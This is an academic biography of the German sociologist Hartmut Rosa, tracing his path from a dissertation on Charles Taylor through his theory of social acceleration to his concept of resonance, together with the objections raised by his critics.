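# Hartmut Rosa: an academic biography, from Charles Taylor to acceleration and resonance

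## Studies and the doctorate on Charles Taylor, 1986–1998

Hartmut Rosa (born 1965 in Lörrach, in south-western Germany) is a sociologist. He holds the chair of general and theoretical sociology at the University of Jena and directs the Max-Weber-Kolleg, the University of Erfurt's institute for advanced study in the cultural and social sciences. He made his name with two theories. Social acceleration is his account of how technology, social change and the pace of life speed up together in modern societies. Resonance is his term for a relation in which something touches a person, the person responds, and the encounter changes them. According to an essay in New Left Review, few other intellectuals on the left are as publicly visible, and in 2023 the German Research Foundation gave him its Leibniz Prize. Rosa studied political science, philosophy and literature rather than sociology, and his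 first book is about the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor. In *Tuning into Harmut Rosa’s systematic romanticism*, the sociologist Frédéric Vandenberghe (2023) finds Taylor's influence in every phase of Rosa's work since.

In the traditional German academic career, a scholar who wants a professorship spends several years after the doctorate on the habilitation, a second major qualification, usually while holding a fixed-term assistant post. The habilitation normally includes a second thesis, often on a topic far from that of the first. The university that accepts it grants the *venia legendi*, the right to teach a named subject independently, and the scholar can then hope for a "call" from a university with a vacant chair. Since 2002, junior professorships have offered an alternative to the habilitation. Rosa followed the traditional route, with a doctorate in 1997, a habilitation in 2004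 and a chair in 2005.

Critical theory, the tradition in which Rosa places himself, began with the Frankfurt School and runs through Theodor Adorno, Herbert Marcuse, Jürgen Habermas and Axel Honneth. In *Tuning Back to the World* (2026), an interview with the philosophers Mario Cosenza and Alessia Gifuni, Rosa traces it to Karl Marx's manuscripts of 1844. Marx argued there that people who do not own the means of production do not own their work either, and that this damages their relation to the activity through which they form themselves. As a result, they also meet one another as competitors, treat nature as a commodity and learn to market themselves. Marx called this condition alienation. According to Rosa, critical theorists share the belief that social conditions produce it and that it is not a fixed part of human life. Adorno looked for it in relations of exchange, Habermas in communication,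 and Honneth in the recognition people give or deny each other. This summary is partisan because it centres the tradition on alienation, although later critical theorists have often cared more about justice. Rosa himself grants that the theme is strongest in the first generation.

### Freiburg, London, Harvard and Mannheim

Rosa enrolled at the University of Freiburg in 1986 to study political science, philosophy and German literature. According to the University of Erfurt's *Curriculum Vitae* of 2025, he finished in 1992/93 with a master's degree and the state examination that qualifies schoolteachers, both with distinction. The German Academic Scholarship Foundation, which funds outstanding students, supported him from 1987 to 1993, first as a student and then as a doctoral candidate.

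The foundation also gave him a grant to spend the winter semester of 1988–89 at the London School of Economics. In *La mia missione è decifrare la nostra forma di vita* (2020), an interview recorded in Prague in 2019 and published in Italian, Rosa speaks of having done his "master" in London, but his CVs list no LSE degree. The German CV of 2024, the University of Erfurt's *Prof. Dr. Dr. h.c. Hartmut Rosa*, lists the LSE and Freiburg together as places of study in a single entry for 1986–1993, with no separate qualification from the LSE.

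During his semester in London, Vandenberghe reports, Rosa discovered the Cambridge School, a group of historians of political thought around Quentin Skinner and J. G. A. Pocock. They read a political text as a contribution to the arguments of its own day, made in the vocabulary then available, whereas older scholarship had read it as part of a timeless debate. Rosa wrote about the school in his master's thesis and again in 1994, in the earliest journal article listed in the University of Erfurt's *Publikationsliste* (2024). There he asked what the school's method could offer a theory of society. Taylor had influenced both Skinner and Pocock, which made it easy for Rosa to move from their work to Taylor's. The move also raised a difficulty, because if political ideas belong to the world that produced them, the same may be true of moral ideas, including the critic's.

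Rosa traces his subject back to a novel he worked on before his dissertation. He told interviewers in 2026 that he had written some 200 pages about high-school students who form a rock band, but never published them. The title contained the phrase "the World is Singing", and he now says the underlying question was whether the world is silent and hostile or gives an answer. He had not yet read Taylor. Looking back at sixty, Rosa may see more continuity than there was, but the theme does appear in the dissertation, which opens with lines by the young Friedrich Nietzsche about a homeless wanderer in a world that has become a mute, cold desert.

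Rosa was also unsure whether he should become an academic at all. In the Prague interview, he recalls confessing his doubts to a professor close to retirement while he was still a doctoral student with a small paid post. He wanted to spend his life studying what makes a life good and which social conditions it needs, but he did not think he had a right to do so at society's expense. The professor told him to drop his scruples, because society needed people who did this work. Rosa says the answer has comforted him ever since.

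In 1995 he went to Harvard University as research assistant to Seyla Benhabib, a political philosopher who works in the line of Habermas and is one of its feminist critics. From 1996 to 1997 he worked at a chair of political science at the University of Mannheim. The English CV of 2025 has "Senior Lecturer" for this job, which makes it sound grander than it was. The German term is *wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter*, a junior post that combines research with teaching, and in the CV on the University of Jena's *Hartmut Rosa* page the translation is "Doctoral Researcher and Lecturer". During these years he also began to attend the annual colloquium on social philosophy in Prague, a meeting place for critical theorists that he would later help to direct. The Humboldt University of Berlin awarded him the doctorate in political science in 1997, *summa cum laude*, and in the same year he moved to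 Jena. (Vandenberghe dates the defence of the thesis to 1996; Rosa gives 1997 in his CVs.)

### Münkler, Honneth and the idea of social pathology

Rosa's CVs list two supervisors, Herfried Münkler first and Honneth second, though many accounts of his education mention only Honneth. Münkler, a political scientist and historian of political ideas, taught at the Humboldt University, which awarded the degree. Honneth did not teach there. The essay in New Left Review places him at the Humboldt, but Rosa told the historian Eli Zaretsky, in an interview for the magazine Public Seminar, that Honneth was at Berlin's Free University. Münkler probably supervised from within the faculty and Honneth from outside it.

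The intellectual debt Rosa talks about is to Honneth. He told Zaretsky that working with Honneth on Taylor was how he "got socialized into the critical theory tradition". In Prague he said that Honneth had also taught him to trust introspection. Sociology students learn early that introspection proves nothing, because people deceive themselves. Rosa answers that people can compare their experience with what others report and revise their account of it. Repeating this many times makes self-deception harder, though it never brings certainty. Much of Rosa's later sociology starts from an experience that he expects the reader to recognise. The method is limited by the range of people he compares experiences with, and he admits that some readers of his book on acceleration did not recognise themselves in it at all. He considers those disagreements the most useful conversations.

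Honneth also supplied a conception of what social philosophy is for. In New Left Review's reconstruction, he argued that a line of thinkers from Jean-Jacques Rousseau through Hegel, Marx, Nietzsche and Freud to the Frankfurt School had all studied what he called social pathology, a term borrowed from medicine. Just as a doctor needs some notion of a healthy body before calling anything a disease, a critic of this kind needs some notion of self-realisation, meaning a life that people can regard as their own and as worth living. On this view, a society is pathological when its normal operation hinders self-realisation.

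The idea differs from injustice. A society could distribute income and rights with perfect fairness while everyone in it alike found life pointless. A theory of justice would give no grounds for criticizing that society, but Honneth's social philosophy would. The medical comparison also shows how the idea can be challenged, since doctors agree fairly well about what a healthy kidney does, while people agree much less about what a successful life is. On this reading, Honneth's thinkers tried to avoid both utopias and metaphysics by working from an analysis of the capitalist economy, but they still needed a conception of the human being. Taylor, the most recent name on Honneth's list, had spent decades working on one.

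### The thesis

Taylor's writings are hard to survey. He began as an activist in the British New Left, attacked behaviourist psychology, wrote a large book on Hegel, took part in Canadian politics, defended the claims of cultural minorities to recognition and, in *Sources of the Self* (1989), told the history of the modern idea of the person. Rosa asked what connects all this. Campus published his 592-page answer, *Identität und kulturelle Praxis* ("Identity and Cultural Practice"), in 1998, with a preface by Honneth. The blurb describes it as the first attempt to bring the separate parts of Taylor's work together into one coherent social philosophy. The book has not been translated into English.

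Rosa found the common thread in philosophical anthropology, the study of what it is to be human. According to Vandenberghe, the book has three parts. In the first, Rosa reconstructs what Taylor takes to be true of all human beings, and in the second, what Taylor thinks is peculiar to modern ones. In the third, he argues that the two accounts do not fit together and proposes some repairs. The book takes its title from the thesis that nobody can form a stable personal identity without a cultural background of shared views and values.

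Part one rests on Taylor's claim that humans are "self-interpreting animals". A person's feelings, aims and character, unlike the properties of a stone, depend in part on how the person understands them. An explanation of human conduct that leaves out the meanings people live by has therefore, in Taylor's phrase, changed the subject. The most important of these meanings involve what Taylor called strong evaluation. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) traces the term to a 1976 essay. Taylor was building on the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who had pointed out that people have desires about their desires, as when a smoker wishes not to want cigarettes. In strong evaluation, a person also judges whether a desire is noble or base, worthy or unworthy.

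Suppose a woman comes home tired on a Friday evening. She chooses soup over pasta because she feels like it. This is a weak evaluation, as she would be the same kind of person if she had felt like pasta. She has also promised to sit with her ill father, but she would much rather stay on the sofa. Knowing which she wants more doesn't settle the matter, because she is troubled by the kind of person she would be if she gave in. She thinks of the words "neglectful" and "loyal", which rank her wishes as lower and higher regardless of how strong they are.

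She ranks loyalty above comfort, and she makes similar rankings about work, friendship and perhaps God. Together, these rankings help her judge where she is in life and which direction is better. Rosa calls such an ordering a moral map. She learned words like "neglectful" from parents, teachers and stories, in what Taylor calls webs of interlocution, and what she can put on her map depends on the values available in her community.

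Taylor calls the next step articulation. At first the woman may feel only a vague unease. When her sister telephones and she tries to explain herself, she finds herself saying that she is not ashamed but angry at always being the one who goes. She may now quarrel about whose turn it is instead of going to her father's bedside, as guilt would have made her do. Finding the word has partly made the feeling what it now is, and in this sense the interpretation belongs to the person and is not a label added afterwards. Much is never put into words, and in the Prague interview Rosa gives the examples of how a factory organises its work and how teenagers in a subculture walk and dress. Both contain an understanding of human life that nobody need ever have stated. Rosa puts less weight on language here than Taylor does.

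The second part traces the history of the maps. Taylor distinguishes three sources of the modern self. In theism, God is the highest good and gives life its direction. The ideal of naturalism, dominant since the Enlightenment, is the detached observer who explains and controls the world, and its great value is autonomy. Expressivism comes from Rousseau and the Romantics, who thought a life succeeds when people are true to an inner nature and feel connected with others and the world around them. Its great value is authenticity. Taylor complains that naturalism has prevailed so completely that its adherents no longer notice it is a moral position. They take it for plain fact, although much of its appeal comes from the ideal of a free person who answers to nobody.

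Politically, this led Taylor, and Rosa after him, into the dispute between liberals and communitarians in the political philosophy of the 1980s and 1990s. Liberals held that the state should stay neutral between conceptions of the good life and leave them to private choice. Communitarians replied that people get such conceptions from a shared culture, which can decay if nobody looks after it in public. Rosa sided with the communitarians in part, without quite accepting the name. In Prague he said that his attachment to the Black Forest, where he grew up, made him a communitarian of sorts. He could not have gone to Berlin, London or New York without that attachment, he said, though it would not have become so strong if he had been unable to leave.

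### Universal claims and cultural relativism

In the third part, Rosa argues that Taylor never decides between universalism and relativism, or between a fixed human essence and a historical one, but moves between them as the argument of the moment requires. Taylor says that all human beings interpret themselves and evaluate strongly, but that they do so with materials from their own culture, and cultures differ. In a society where the eldest son cares for the old, a daughter might stay at home that evening with an easy conscience, unlike the woman on the sofa. If the good exists only within a form of life, both women are right by the standards of their own cultures, and there is no more to say. But people who evaluate strongly do not experience the good this way. The woman on the sofa takes neglect to be actually bad, whatever people here or elsewhere think, and Taylor insists that philosophers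 must take such experience seriously. He therefore needs goods that are more than local custom, but his account of where people get their goods makes them look local.

Rosa had worked on relativism before he finished the thesis. *Goods and life-forms* (Rosa, 1995), an article in the British journal Radical Philosophy, is devoted to relativism in Taylor's political philosophy. It starts from the political theorist John Gunnell's discussion of the "threat" of relativism and then turns to Taylor's ideas about agency and identity. A year later Rosa published a companion piece on cultural relativism and social criticism in the journal Constellations. The problem mattered to a student of Honneth because a critic who calls a society sick must be able to say by what standard, and a relativist seems to have none except the society's own.

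In 2026, Rosa said that he had "explicitly described" himself as a cultural relativist when he wrote the dissertation, and the two articles make this recollection credible. He meant that forms of life arise and change in history and shape the people who live in them, so humans have no fixed substance. But he noticed that this was already a general claim about human beings, and with Taylor's help he kept what he calls a minimal conception of human nature. On this conception, people interpret themselves, always with others, through conversation and shared practices. They also evaluate strongly, in that they always have some orientation toward a good, although the content of that good varies from one age to another.

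This position is cleaner than the one he criticised, and it gives a critic two grounds for criticism. One can leave open what people ought to value and still object to conditions that prevent them from forming or following any strong evaluations. One can also fault a society whose institutions and habits do not express the ideals its members profess. Vandenberghe finds this second argument in the early Rosa, who holds that too much strain between professed ideals and practice leads to personal and social crises. Neither argument helps much against a society whose members have firm values, live by them and are cruel, because the form of their values is intact and only the content is wrong.

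Some readers of Taylor do not think he needed rescuing in this way. *Culturalist Moral Realism* draws on Taylor to defend a theory in which values depend on culture but are still real, so judgements about them can be correct or mistaken. On that view, Taylor has separate realisms for the natural sciences, persons and goods, and Rosa mistook the differences between them for wavering. Vandenberghe, by contrast, credits Rosa with finding the rift but thinks he was too gentle with the rest of Taylor's thought, especially its communitarianism and Catholic sensibility. Vandenberghe argues that Rosa could have kept the link with critical theory more easily by building on Habermas or Honneth, because they allow critics to appeal to reason rather than only to the standards of any one society.

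## Jena, New York and the habilitation on acceleration, 1997–2005

In 1997 the Institute of Sociology at the University of Jena hired Rosa, who had recently earned a doctorate in political science, as a *wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter*, the same kind of junior post he had held at Mannheim. He was a *wissenschaftlicher Assistent*, the usual post for writing a habilitation, from 1999 to 2004, according to his CV on the website of the Saxon Academy of Sciences in Leipzig.

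Rosa changed his subject as well as his discipline. Discussing the change with Zaretsky, he said that nobody can understand modern society, or "the throbbing heart of capitalism", without seeing that it permanently speeds up social life. His 1998 article in Constellations, on liberal freedom and the good life, links his old subject to the new one. He later cited it for the point that rapid social change frustrates any conception of the good life built on long commitments and stability. If he is right, the pace of a society can rule out some ways of life even when the state's laws are as neutral as liberals ask.

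Rosa's first article on acceleration itself, "Bewegung und Beharrung" ("Movement and Inertia"), appeared in the social science journal *Leviathan* in 1999, according to his *List of Publications*. In 2001 he published a long survey of the literature on time in late modernity, then left for New York.

### The New School and the habilitation

A Feodor Lynen Research Fellowship, with which the Humboldt Foundation sends researchers from Germany abroad, paid for the stay. The foundation lists 1 September 2001 as the start date and the sociologist Andrew Arato, of the New School for Social Research, as Rosa's host. Rosa told Zaretsky that he chose New York because it was reputed to be the fastest city in the world, whereas he came from the Black Forest, where life is slow, and because he considered the New School the heart of critical theory in North America. He stayed a year, taught some courses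 in sociology and political science, and says he wrote the acceleration book there. He presumably means the main draft, since Jena accepted the thesis only in 2004. In 2002 he and the philosopher Arto Laitinen published an interview with Taylor that dealt partly with the consequences of the 11 September attacks, which took place ten days after the fellowship began.

Rosa has been an affiliated professor in the New School's departments of sociology and political science since 2002, and he returned to teach in the spring terms of 2004 and 2006. Some biographies describe this as a visiting professorship from 2001 to 2006, but he was a research fellow in the first of those years and worked mainly in Germany in the others.

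The fellowship also led to a long article in *Constellations* in 2003, which later appeared in Spanish as *Aceleración social* (Rosa, 2011). The article contains most of the theory in short form. The journal printed it with replies by the political scientist William Scheuerman and two sociologists of time, Barbara Adam and Carmen Leccardi.

In 2004 Jena accepted Rosa's thesis on social acceleration as his habilitation. The University of Erfurt CV records a double *venia legendi*, for sociology and political science. He immediately began working in the second subject as an interim professor, temporarily filling a vacant chair of political theory at Essen in 2004 and one of political science at Augsburg in 2004–05. Suhrkamp published the thesis in 2005 as *Beschleunigung* ("Acceleration"), and an English translation, *Social Acceleration*, followed in 2013.

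### Three kinds of acceleration

Max Weber described modernization as the spread of rational calculation, Émile Durkheim as the division of society into specialised parts, Georg Simmel as the growth of individuality, and Marx as the mastery of nature. Rosa argues that these founders of sociology all neglected time. He also argues that, contrary to the popular view, not everything is getting faster, since traffic jams slow people down and a cold lasts as long as ever. The chapter *What Is Social Acceleration?* (Rosa, 2013) defines acceleration as an increase in quantity per unit of time. Its examples are kilometres per hour, jobs per working life and activities per day, which correspond to his three kinds of acceleration.

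Technical acceleration is the deliberate speeding up of goal-directed processes, above all transport, communication and production. It is the easiest form of acceleration to measure. Top travelling speeds rose from about 15 kilometres an hour before industrialisation to well over 1,000. A crossing from Europe to America took several weeks in the eighteenth century and now takes about six hours. By Rosa's reckoning, faster travel has shrunk the world to about a sixtieth of its former size.

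The acceleration of social change is harder to measure. Rosa measures it by what the philosopher Hermann Lübbe called the "contraction of the present". The present here means the period during which people can rely on past experience to decide what to do, and it contracts when that experience goes out of date sooner. Rosa's main examples are work and the family. In agrarian societies a son took over his father's occupation, and the structure of the household outlasted the people in it. In the industrial age people chose an occupation and a spouse, usually for life. Many now change both several times, so a change that used to take generations happens within one.

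These are simplified types, and Rosa admits that they prove little. Other writers point out that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million listeners, television took 13 to reach as many viewers, and the internet took barely four to reach as many connections. Rosa replies that sociologists have never agreed on what counts as a fundamental change, so the claim that change is accelerating "is also not on solid ground". The historian Peter Laslett distinguished nineteen types of social change but still had to rely on impressions.

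Rosa defines the third kind, the acceleration of the pace of life, as an increase in the number of things people do or experience in a given time. They can eat faster, skip breaks between activities or do several things at once. They also feel rushed and fear they will not keep up. The evidence for this kind is also mixed. Rosa cites findings that people sleep less and eat faster than their ancestors did, but he warns that long-run data are scarce and notes that some parents spend more time with their children than parents used to.

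### Why faster technology does not free time

Technical acceleration lets people finish each task sooner, but in Rosa's explanation they still run short of time when the number of tasks rises faster than the time per task falls. Suppose an office worker answers ten letters a day at 12 minutes each, which takes her 120 minutes. E-mail cuts the time per message to 6 minutes, so ten messages would take 60 minutes and free an hour. But she now gets forty e-mails, which take her 240 minutes, twice as long as the letters did. Rosa's own example in the 2003 article has the same ratio, with people travelling twice as fast but having to cover four times the distance.

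Technology alone cannot explain the shortage of time, because a faster car does not make anyone drive further. Rosa therefore argues that people lack time despite their machines, and he looks for what makes the number of tasks grow.

Rosa supports the rule with a 1975 American time-use study of 2,406 people. Owners of dishwashers spent a minute more at home each day than people without one, and owners of washing machines four minutes more. This is weak evidence that the machines had an effect, since households with more washing to do may be more likely to buy them. The time-use researchers John Robinson and Geoffrey Godbey concluded from such data that gains in speed and growth in tasks roughly cancel out, in which case the pace of life would not change. Rosa answers that people may do more in an hour of housework than they used to, because they cook and vacuum at the same time. That is plausible,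 but he concedes that time-use studies can hardly capture it. Robinson and Godbey had even announced a "Great American Slowdown" in 1996, but when Rosa checked with Robinson in January 2002, Robinson said he had no conclusive evidence either way.

### The circle and its three motors

Each kind of acceleration drives the next. New technology changes how people work and deal with one another; the internet, for instance, created new occupations and forms of contact. This speeds up social change. What people know, own and can do then goes out of date sooner, and they have to do more just to keep their place. Rosa compares them to Marx's capitalist, who cannot rest because his rivals would overtake him, and says that they stand on a "slippery slope". Carrigan (2017), in *On Social Acceleration*, relays another version of the image, in which people run up several downward escalators at once. They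 pack more into each day, run short of time and look for faster technology, which starts the cycle again.

The circle sustains itself, but this does not explain how it began or why it took hold in Western societies. To account for both, Rosa adds three external motors, each of which mainly drives one kind of acceleration.

The economic motor, capitalism, drives technology. Employers pay workers for their time, so saving time saves money, and the first firm to bring out a new product earns extra profits until its competitors catch up.

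The structural motor drives social change. Rosa takes it from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that modern society consists of specialised systems such as law, science, politics and the economy, with no centre to coordinate them. These systems open up far more possibilities than anyone can deal with at once. The systems have to work through these possibilities one after another, and faster as the possibilities multiply.

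The cultural motor speeds up the pace of life, and it owes most to Rosa's training with Taylor because it is a modern idea of the good life. As fewer people counted on a higher life after death, more of them wanted to experience as much as possible of what the world offers before they died. Someone who lives twice as fast can fit in twice as much, so acceleration replaces eternal life as an answer to death. But the inventions that help people do more also add to what they could be doing, so their share of what is on offer shrinks however fast they live. Rosa notes that someone watching one television channel thirty years earlier missed two or three other programmes, while a viewer with cable misses hundreds. The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2014) thinks this account leaves out people who no longer believe they are going anywhere and enjoy speed for its own sake.

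Much in modern life also slows down or stays slow, and Rosa has to show that this does not balance the acceleration. Bodies and ecosystems have natural limits. Groups such as the Amish live apart from modern time. Traffic jams and, on some accounts, depression are side effects of speed. Some people slow down on purpose, either because they oppose modern society or because they want to work faster afterwards, as a manager at a yoga retreat might. Rosa regards all of these as remnants, as reactions to acceleration or as aids to it, though he admits that this is hard to prove. He says the thesis would fail if slowness and plentiful time turned out to be typical of the elites who set trends, and not only of the old, the poor and the unemployed.

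### Slow politics and "frenetic standstill"

The specialised systems of modern society do not all speed up equally. Rosa calls the result desynchronization, and democratic politics suffers most from it. Markets and laboratories can move faster, but citizens and parliaments need time to deliberate. They need more time than before because they share fewer assumptions, they cannot foresee the conditions under which a law will operate, and some decisions, such as those on nuclear power or genetic engineering, have effects that reach far into the future. Meanwhile, the number of matters to regulate grows, and there is less time to decide each one. Legislators may negotiate for years over a law on cloning and pass it after researchers have moved on to other techniques.

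Decisions therefore move to courts, markets and private individuals, and governments react to events instead of shaping them. In an English text on mobility, Rosa writes that democracy "is no longer the pace-maker of social change". The nation state and its bureaucracy once helped to speed society up by standardising language, law and time, and their stability made long-term investment possible. Companies now experience both as brakes. In March 2000, however, Swiss voters rejected an "acceleration initiative" that would have shortened democratic procedures so that lawmakers could keep up.

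A similar change takes place in individual lives. Rosa noticed that people who might once have said they were bakers now say they are working as bakers for the moment. They no longer plan their lives as a whole but decide from one situation to the next. This raises the problem of his dissertation again, because Rosa holds that an autonomous life needs long-term commitments, by which a person knows what comes first and where their life is heading. When these dissolve, frantic activity can come to feel as if time has frozen.

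Rosa calls this condition, in both individuals and politics, "frenetic standstill" (*rasender Stillstand*), a phrase Vandenberghe traces to the French theorist Paul Virilio. Events follow one another ever faster, but nobody can see them as progress toward anything. Modern societies promised that people would govern themselves, individually and together. In Rosa's account, acceleration first helped them do so but has now gone so far that it prevents them from doing so. He can therefore criticise modern society by its own standard.

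### Objections

The book established Rosa's reputation, and some reviewers of the English edition praised it. Barker (2013), writing in the London School of Economics' *Book Review*, found it convincingly argued and took it as a sign that critical theory is still relevant to present-day life.

Critics have most often objected that the theory goes beyond the evidence. Carrigan (2014) complains that Rosa admits some of his claims are empirically doubtful but treats the doubt as secondary. People respond to pressure in different ways, and their responses affect how society changes. A theorist who leaves out this variation will inevitably find that acceleration follows its own logic, whatever people do. In 2021 the sociologist Filip Vostal likewise asked for more field research and fewer sweeping inferences. Rosa's candour about the weak data does not answer this objection, because his strongest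 conclusions, about the end of politics and of the planned life, depend on the acceleration of social change, the kind of acceleration he finds hardest to measure.

Others think he understates capitalism's role. In a text reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *Deceleration*, Jamie Ranger objects that the pursuit of profit and the demands of employers set the pace. Rosa answered this kind of objection in 2010 by saying that he takes acceleration to be the "dynamis", or moving force, of modern society, not its basis. He had argued more fully in 2003 that competition cannot explain why so many people welcomed speed and expected happiness from it, and that without this cultural appeal capitalism itself might not have succeeded. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a single cause, but it does not settle who decides how fast employees, such as warehouse workers, have to work.

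The book's gloomy conclusion troubled even sympathetic readers. The reviewer for the French online journal La Vie des idées (2011) found the tone catastrophist and saw little room in it for politics or criticism. Vandenberghe says the critique "overshoots its mark" and detects in it a hidden hostility to modernity. The book is more cautious in places than these readers suggest. Rosa recalls that the first railway passengers fell ill from looking out of the window, until they learned to rest their eyes on the distance. He leaves open whether present anxieties will pass in the same way or are a sign that people have reached a real limit. He has also complained that the media took him for an advocate of slowness.

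Before the exchange in *Constellations*, Scheuerman had argued that institutional reform could synchronise politics and the economy again. Rosa noted their disagreement and was less hopeful. In his view, politicians who want to steer the economy must either match its speed, which deliberation does not allow, or slow it down by force, which would end the independence of the specialised systems on which modern society depends. Rosa and Scheuerman nevertheless edited a reader, *High-Speed Society* (2009), and reprinted the 2003 article in it.

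## The Jena chair and the turn from acceleration to resonance, 2005–2016

In 2005, the year *Beschleunigung* came out, Rosa took up his chair at Jena. According to the University of Erfurt CV, the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland offered him a professorship a year later, which he declined. He became co-editor of the journal *Time & Society* in 2008, and from 2009 he built up a master's programme in the theory of society. His next major work, *Resonanz*, appeared in 2016, but Vandenberghe finds parts of it in Rosa's inaugural lecture at Jena.

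### Dörre, Lessenich and the spoiled cake

Rosa and two other sociologists at Jena, Klaus Dörre and Stephan Lessenich, each used a different concept to explain what keeps capitalism moving. Rosa's was acceleration. Dörre, who studies work and industry, called it appropriation (*Landnahme*, literally the taking of land). He drew on Rosa Luxemburg's idea that capitalism has to expand into areas that markets do not yet govern, as happens when a state privatises its hospitals. Lessenich, who studies the welfare state, spoke of activation, by which he meant that governments that once insured citizens against misfortune now press them to stay healthy, employable and busy.

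In 2009 Dörre, Lessenich and Rosa published a debate book, *Soziologie – Kapitalismus – Kritik*, in which each set out a theory, criticised the other two and answered their criticism. They agreed that sociologists should criticise capitalism but disagreed about what is wrong with it. The French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Ève Chiapello had distinguished a "social critique" of exploitation and inequality from an "artistic critique" of empty and inauthentic lives. Dörre was closer to the social critique and Rosa to the artistic one, while Lessenich thought it a mistake to choose between them.

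In the title of his closing essay, Rosa asks what to do with a cake that has gone bad. Most of the left argues about who gets how much, but he thinks dividing a spoiled cake more fairly helps nobody. The image is a little unfair to his colleagues, because a temporary worker who cannot pay the rent would gain a good deal from a larger share.

From 2011 to 2020 the three directed a centre for advanced studies on growth societies at Jena, funded by the German Research Foundation. Its title combined their concepts, "Landnahme, Beschleunigung, Aktivierung", and its visiting fellows included Zaretsky. By 2017, in a joint article in *Theory, Culture & Society*, they were presenting the concepts as parts of one account. In Vandenberghe's summary, the economy accumulates through appropriation, technology advances through acceleration and the state governs through activation.

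### Dynamic stabilization

Rosa contributed a new definition of modernity to this account. In *Acceleration and Resonance*, an interview given soon after *Resonanz* came out, he told the sociologist Bjørn Schiermer that a society is modern if it needs growth, acceleration and innovation merely to maintain its structure. He calls this dynamic stabilization.

The economy is the easiest case. Suppose a firm employs 100 people who build 1,000 tables a year, and new machines let each of them build 2 per cent more. If the firm still sells 1,000 tables, it needs only 98 workers. Just to keep all 100 employed, it must sell 1,020, and the following year it must raise sales again from that higher level. If many firms fail to increase sales, unemployment rises and tax revenue falls just when the state has more people to support.

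In 2005 Rosa described acceleration as a cycle that drives itself. He now treats it, along with growth and innovation, as necessary to modern institutions. This helps explain the "frenetic standstill" of the earlier book, since all the movement only keeps the basic order in place. It also makes the problem harder to solve, because a society that depends on acceleration cannot slow down without changing in other ways. Rosa mocks politicians who promise more growth, competition and innovation along with more free time.

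He had meanwhile added competition to the motors of acceleration. Competition began in the economy, but schools, scientists, political parties and individuals now compete too. As in 2003, he argues that people are attracted to acceleration as well as pressured into it. He now attributes the attraction to what he calls the "Triple A" approach to the good life, the belief that life improves as more of the world becomes available, attainable and accessible. A child with a bicycle can reach the end of the village and beyond. At 18, a car brings the nearest city's discos within range, and later an aeroplane does the same for other continents. A smartphone makes all one's friends reachable. Wealth likewise measures how much of the world a person can reach.

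Rosa considers this programme self-defeating. People collectively destroy the natural world they wanted to bring within reach, and individuals may find that what they have reached no longer means anything to them. He regards burnout as the extreme form of this experience.

### From speed to alienation

Rosa complained to Zaretsky that after *Beschleunigung* people called him the "Guru of Deceleration", and he told Schiermer that they had also made him its pope and prophet. He had written little about deceleration and did not recommend it. He points out that nobody wants a slow fire engine or internet connection, and that a slow roller coaster is no fun. In his view, people who dream of slowing down really want a different relation to the people, things and places around them, and speed does harm only when it alienates.

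He made this argument in a short English book, *Alienation and Acceleration* (2010). By alienation he means a distorted relation to the world, in which people, work, things or oneself no longer seem to respond. As Vandenberghe notes, Rosa was building on the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who had revived Marx's concept in 2005. Acceleration produces alienation because a relation to a place, a thing or a person takes time to form. Someone who moves every two years hardly gets to know the neighbours, and someone who replaces a telephone every two years never learns to repair it. In the same book Rosa calls social acceleration a new form of totalitarianism because it presses on everyone in every part of life. The word is too strong, since people are not imprisoned for failing to keep up, but it conveys how little he thinks individuals can do about the pressure by themselves.

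The turn to alienation sharpened the old dispute with Dörre. Rosa accepts that capitalism is unjust, but he thinks its winners live badly too. In the New Left Review essay *Antidotes to Alienation*, Grama treats the view that rich and poor are both alienated with some irony. Rosa goes further and holds that alienation has to be overcome first. He appeals to passages in Marx's 1844 manuscripts that derive private property from alienated labour rather than the reverse. Once people relate to the world differently, he told Zaretsky, they will see how stupid the present distribution is and find ways to change it. He does not explain why those who profit from the distribution would then give it up, and on this point Dörre's position looks stronger.

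### The opposite of alienation

Anyone who criticises alienation needs some idea of a life without it. Rosa thinks critical theorists dropped the concept of alienation because they could no longer say what such a life would be, and he found fault with each of the usual accounts of it.

On the oldest account, people are alienated when they cannot live as human nature requires, but Rosa considers human beings too malleable for anyone to say what that nature is. The minimal conception he had kept from Taylor does not help, because it leaves open what people should value.

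Authenticity assumes that a person already has a self to be true to. If a farmer's son discovers at thirty that he would rather teach, then by this standard he has either betrayed himself or never been himself before. Rosa wants to allow that the son has changed, possibly for the better. For the same reason, Rosa objects to tying whole communities to an inherited form of life.

Autonomy does not rule out alienation, although it seems more promising because alienated people often feel that others run their lives. A lawyer who chose her career freely and sets her own hours can still feel nothing for her work, and someone overwhelmed by a piece of music has lost control without being alienated. In *Resonanz*, as Neuhann and Kaczynski (2016) explain in their review, Rosa also blames the modern idea of autonomy for feeding acceleration. If everyone must decide privately what a good life is, a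 theory of justice can only address how to distribute the means, and more means always look better than fewer. He keeps autonomy because people need it to speak with a voice of their own, but it does not help them learn how to listen.

These objections also apply to Rosa's own earlier books. He admits to Schiermer that he used to think the opposite of alienation might be authenticity and autonomy together, whereas he now thinks it is resonance. In *Die Quelle aller Angst und die Nabelschnur zum Leben*, a lecture on the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, he recalls that he nearly gave up the new book halfway through because he felt that Fromm had already said the essential things.

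### What resonance is

Rosa opens *Resonanz*, a book of more than 800 pages, by suggesting that if acceleration is the problem, resonance may be the solution. He defines resonance as a form of relationship, which may involve strong feelings but is not itself a feeling. In his later summaries it has four elements, which a baker at work can illustrate.

One damp morning a baker notices that the dough is unusually soft and sticky, and it holds her attention (affection). She adds flour and folds it differently, and the dough tightens under her hands, so she finds that she can achieve something (self-efficacy). The dough becomes a better loaf, and she handles dough a little differently from then on (transformation). She could not have arranged this, since the same recipe may not move her tomorrow (uncontrollability). If she had been watching the clock to get 400 rolls out by six, the dough would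 have been an obstacle and her relation to it mute.

Taylor's influence shows in Rosa's view, as Vandenberghe describes it, that resonance occurs only where strong evaluation is involved. The baker must think that good bread is worth making whether or not she feels like it. The example also shows where Rosa departs from Honneth, since recognition passes between people, whereas resonance can connect a person with a thing such as dough. Rosa therefore distinguishes three axes of resonance. The horizontal axis connects people with each other in love, friendship and democratic politics. The diagonal axis connects them with things, for example in work, school or sport. The vertical axis connects them with the world as a whole through religion, nature, art and history.

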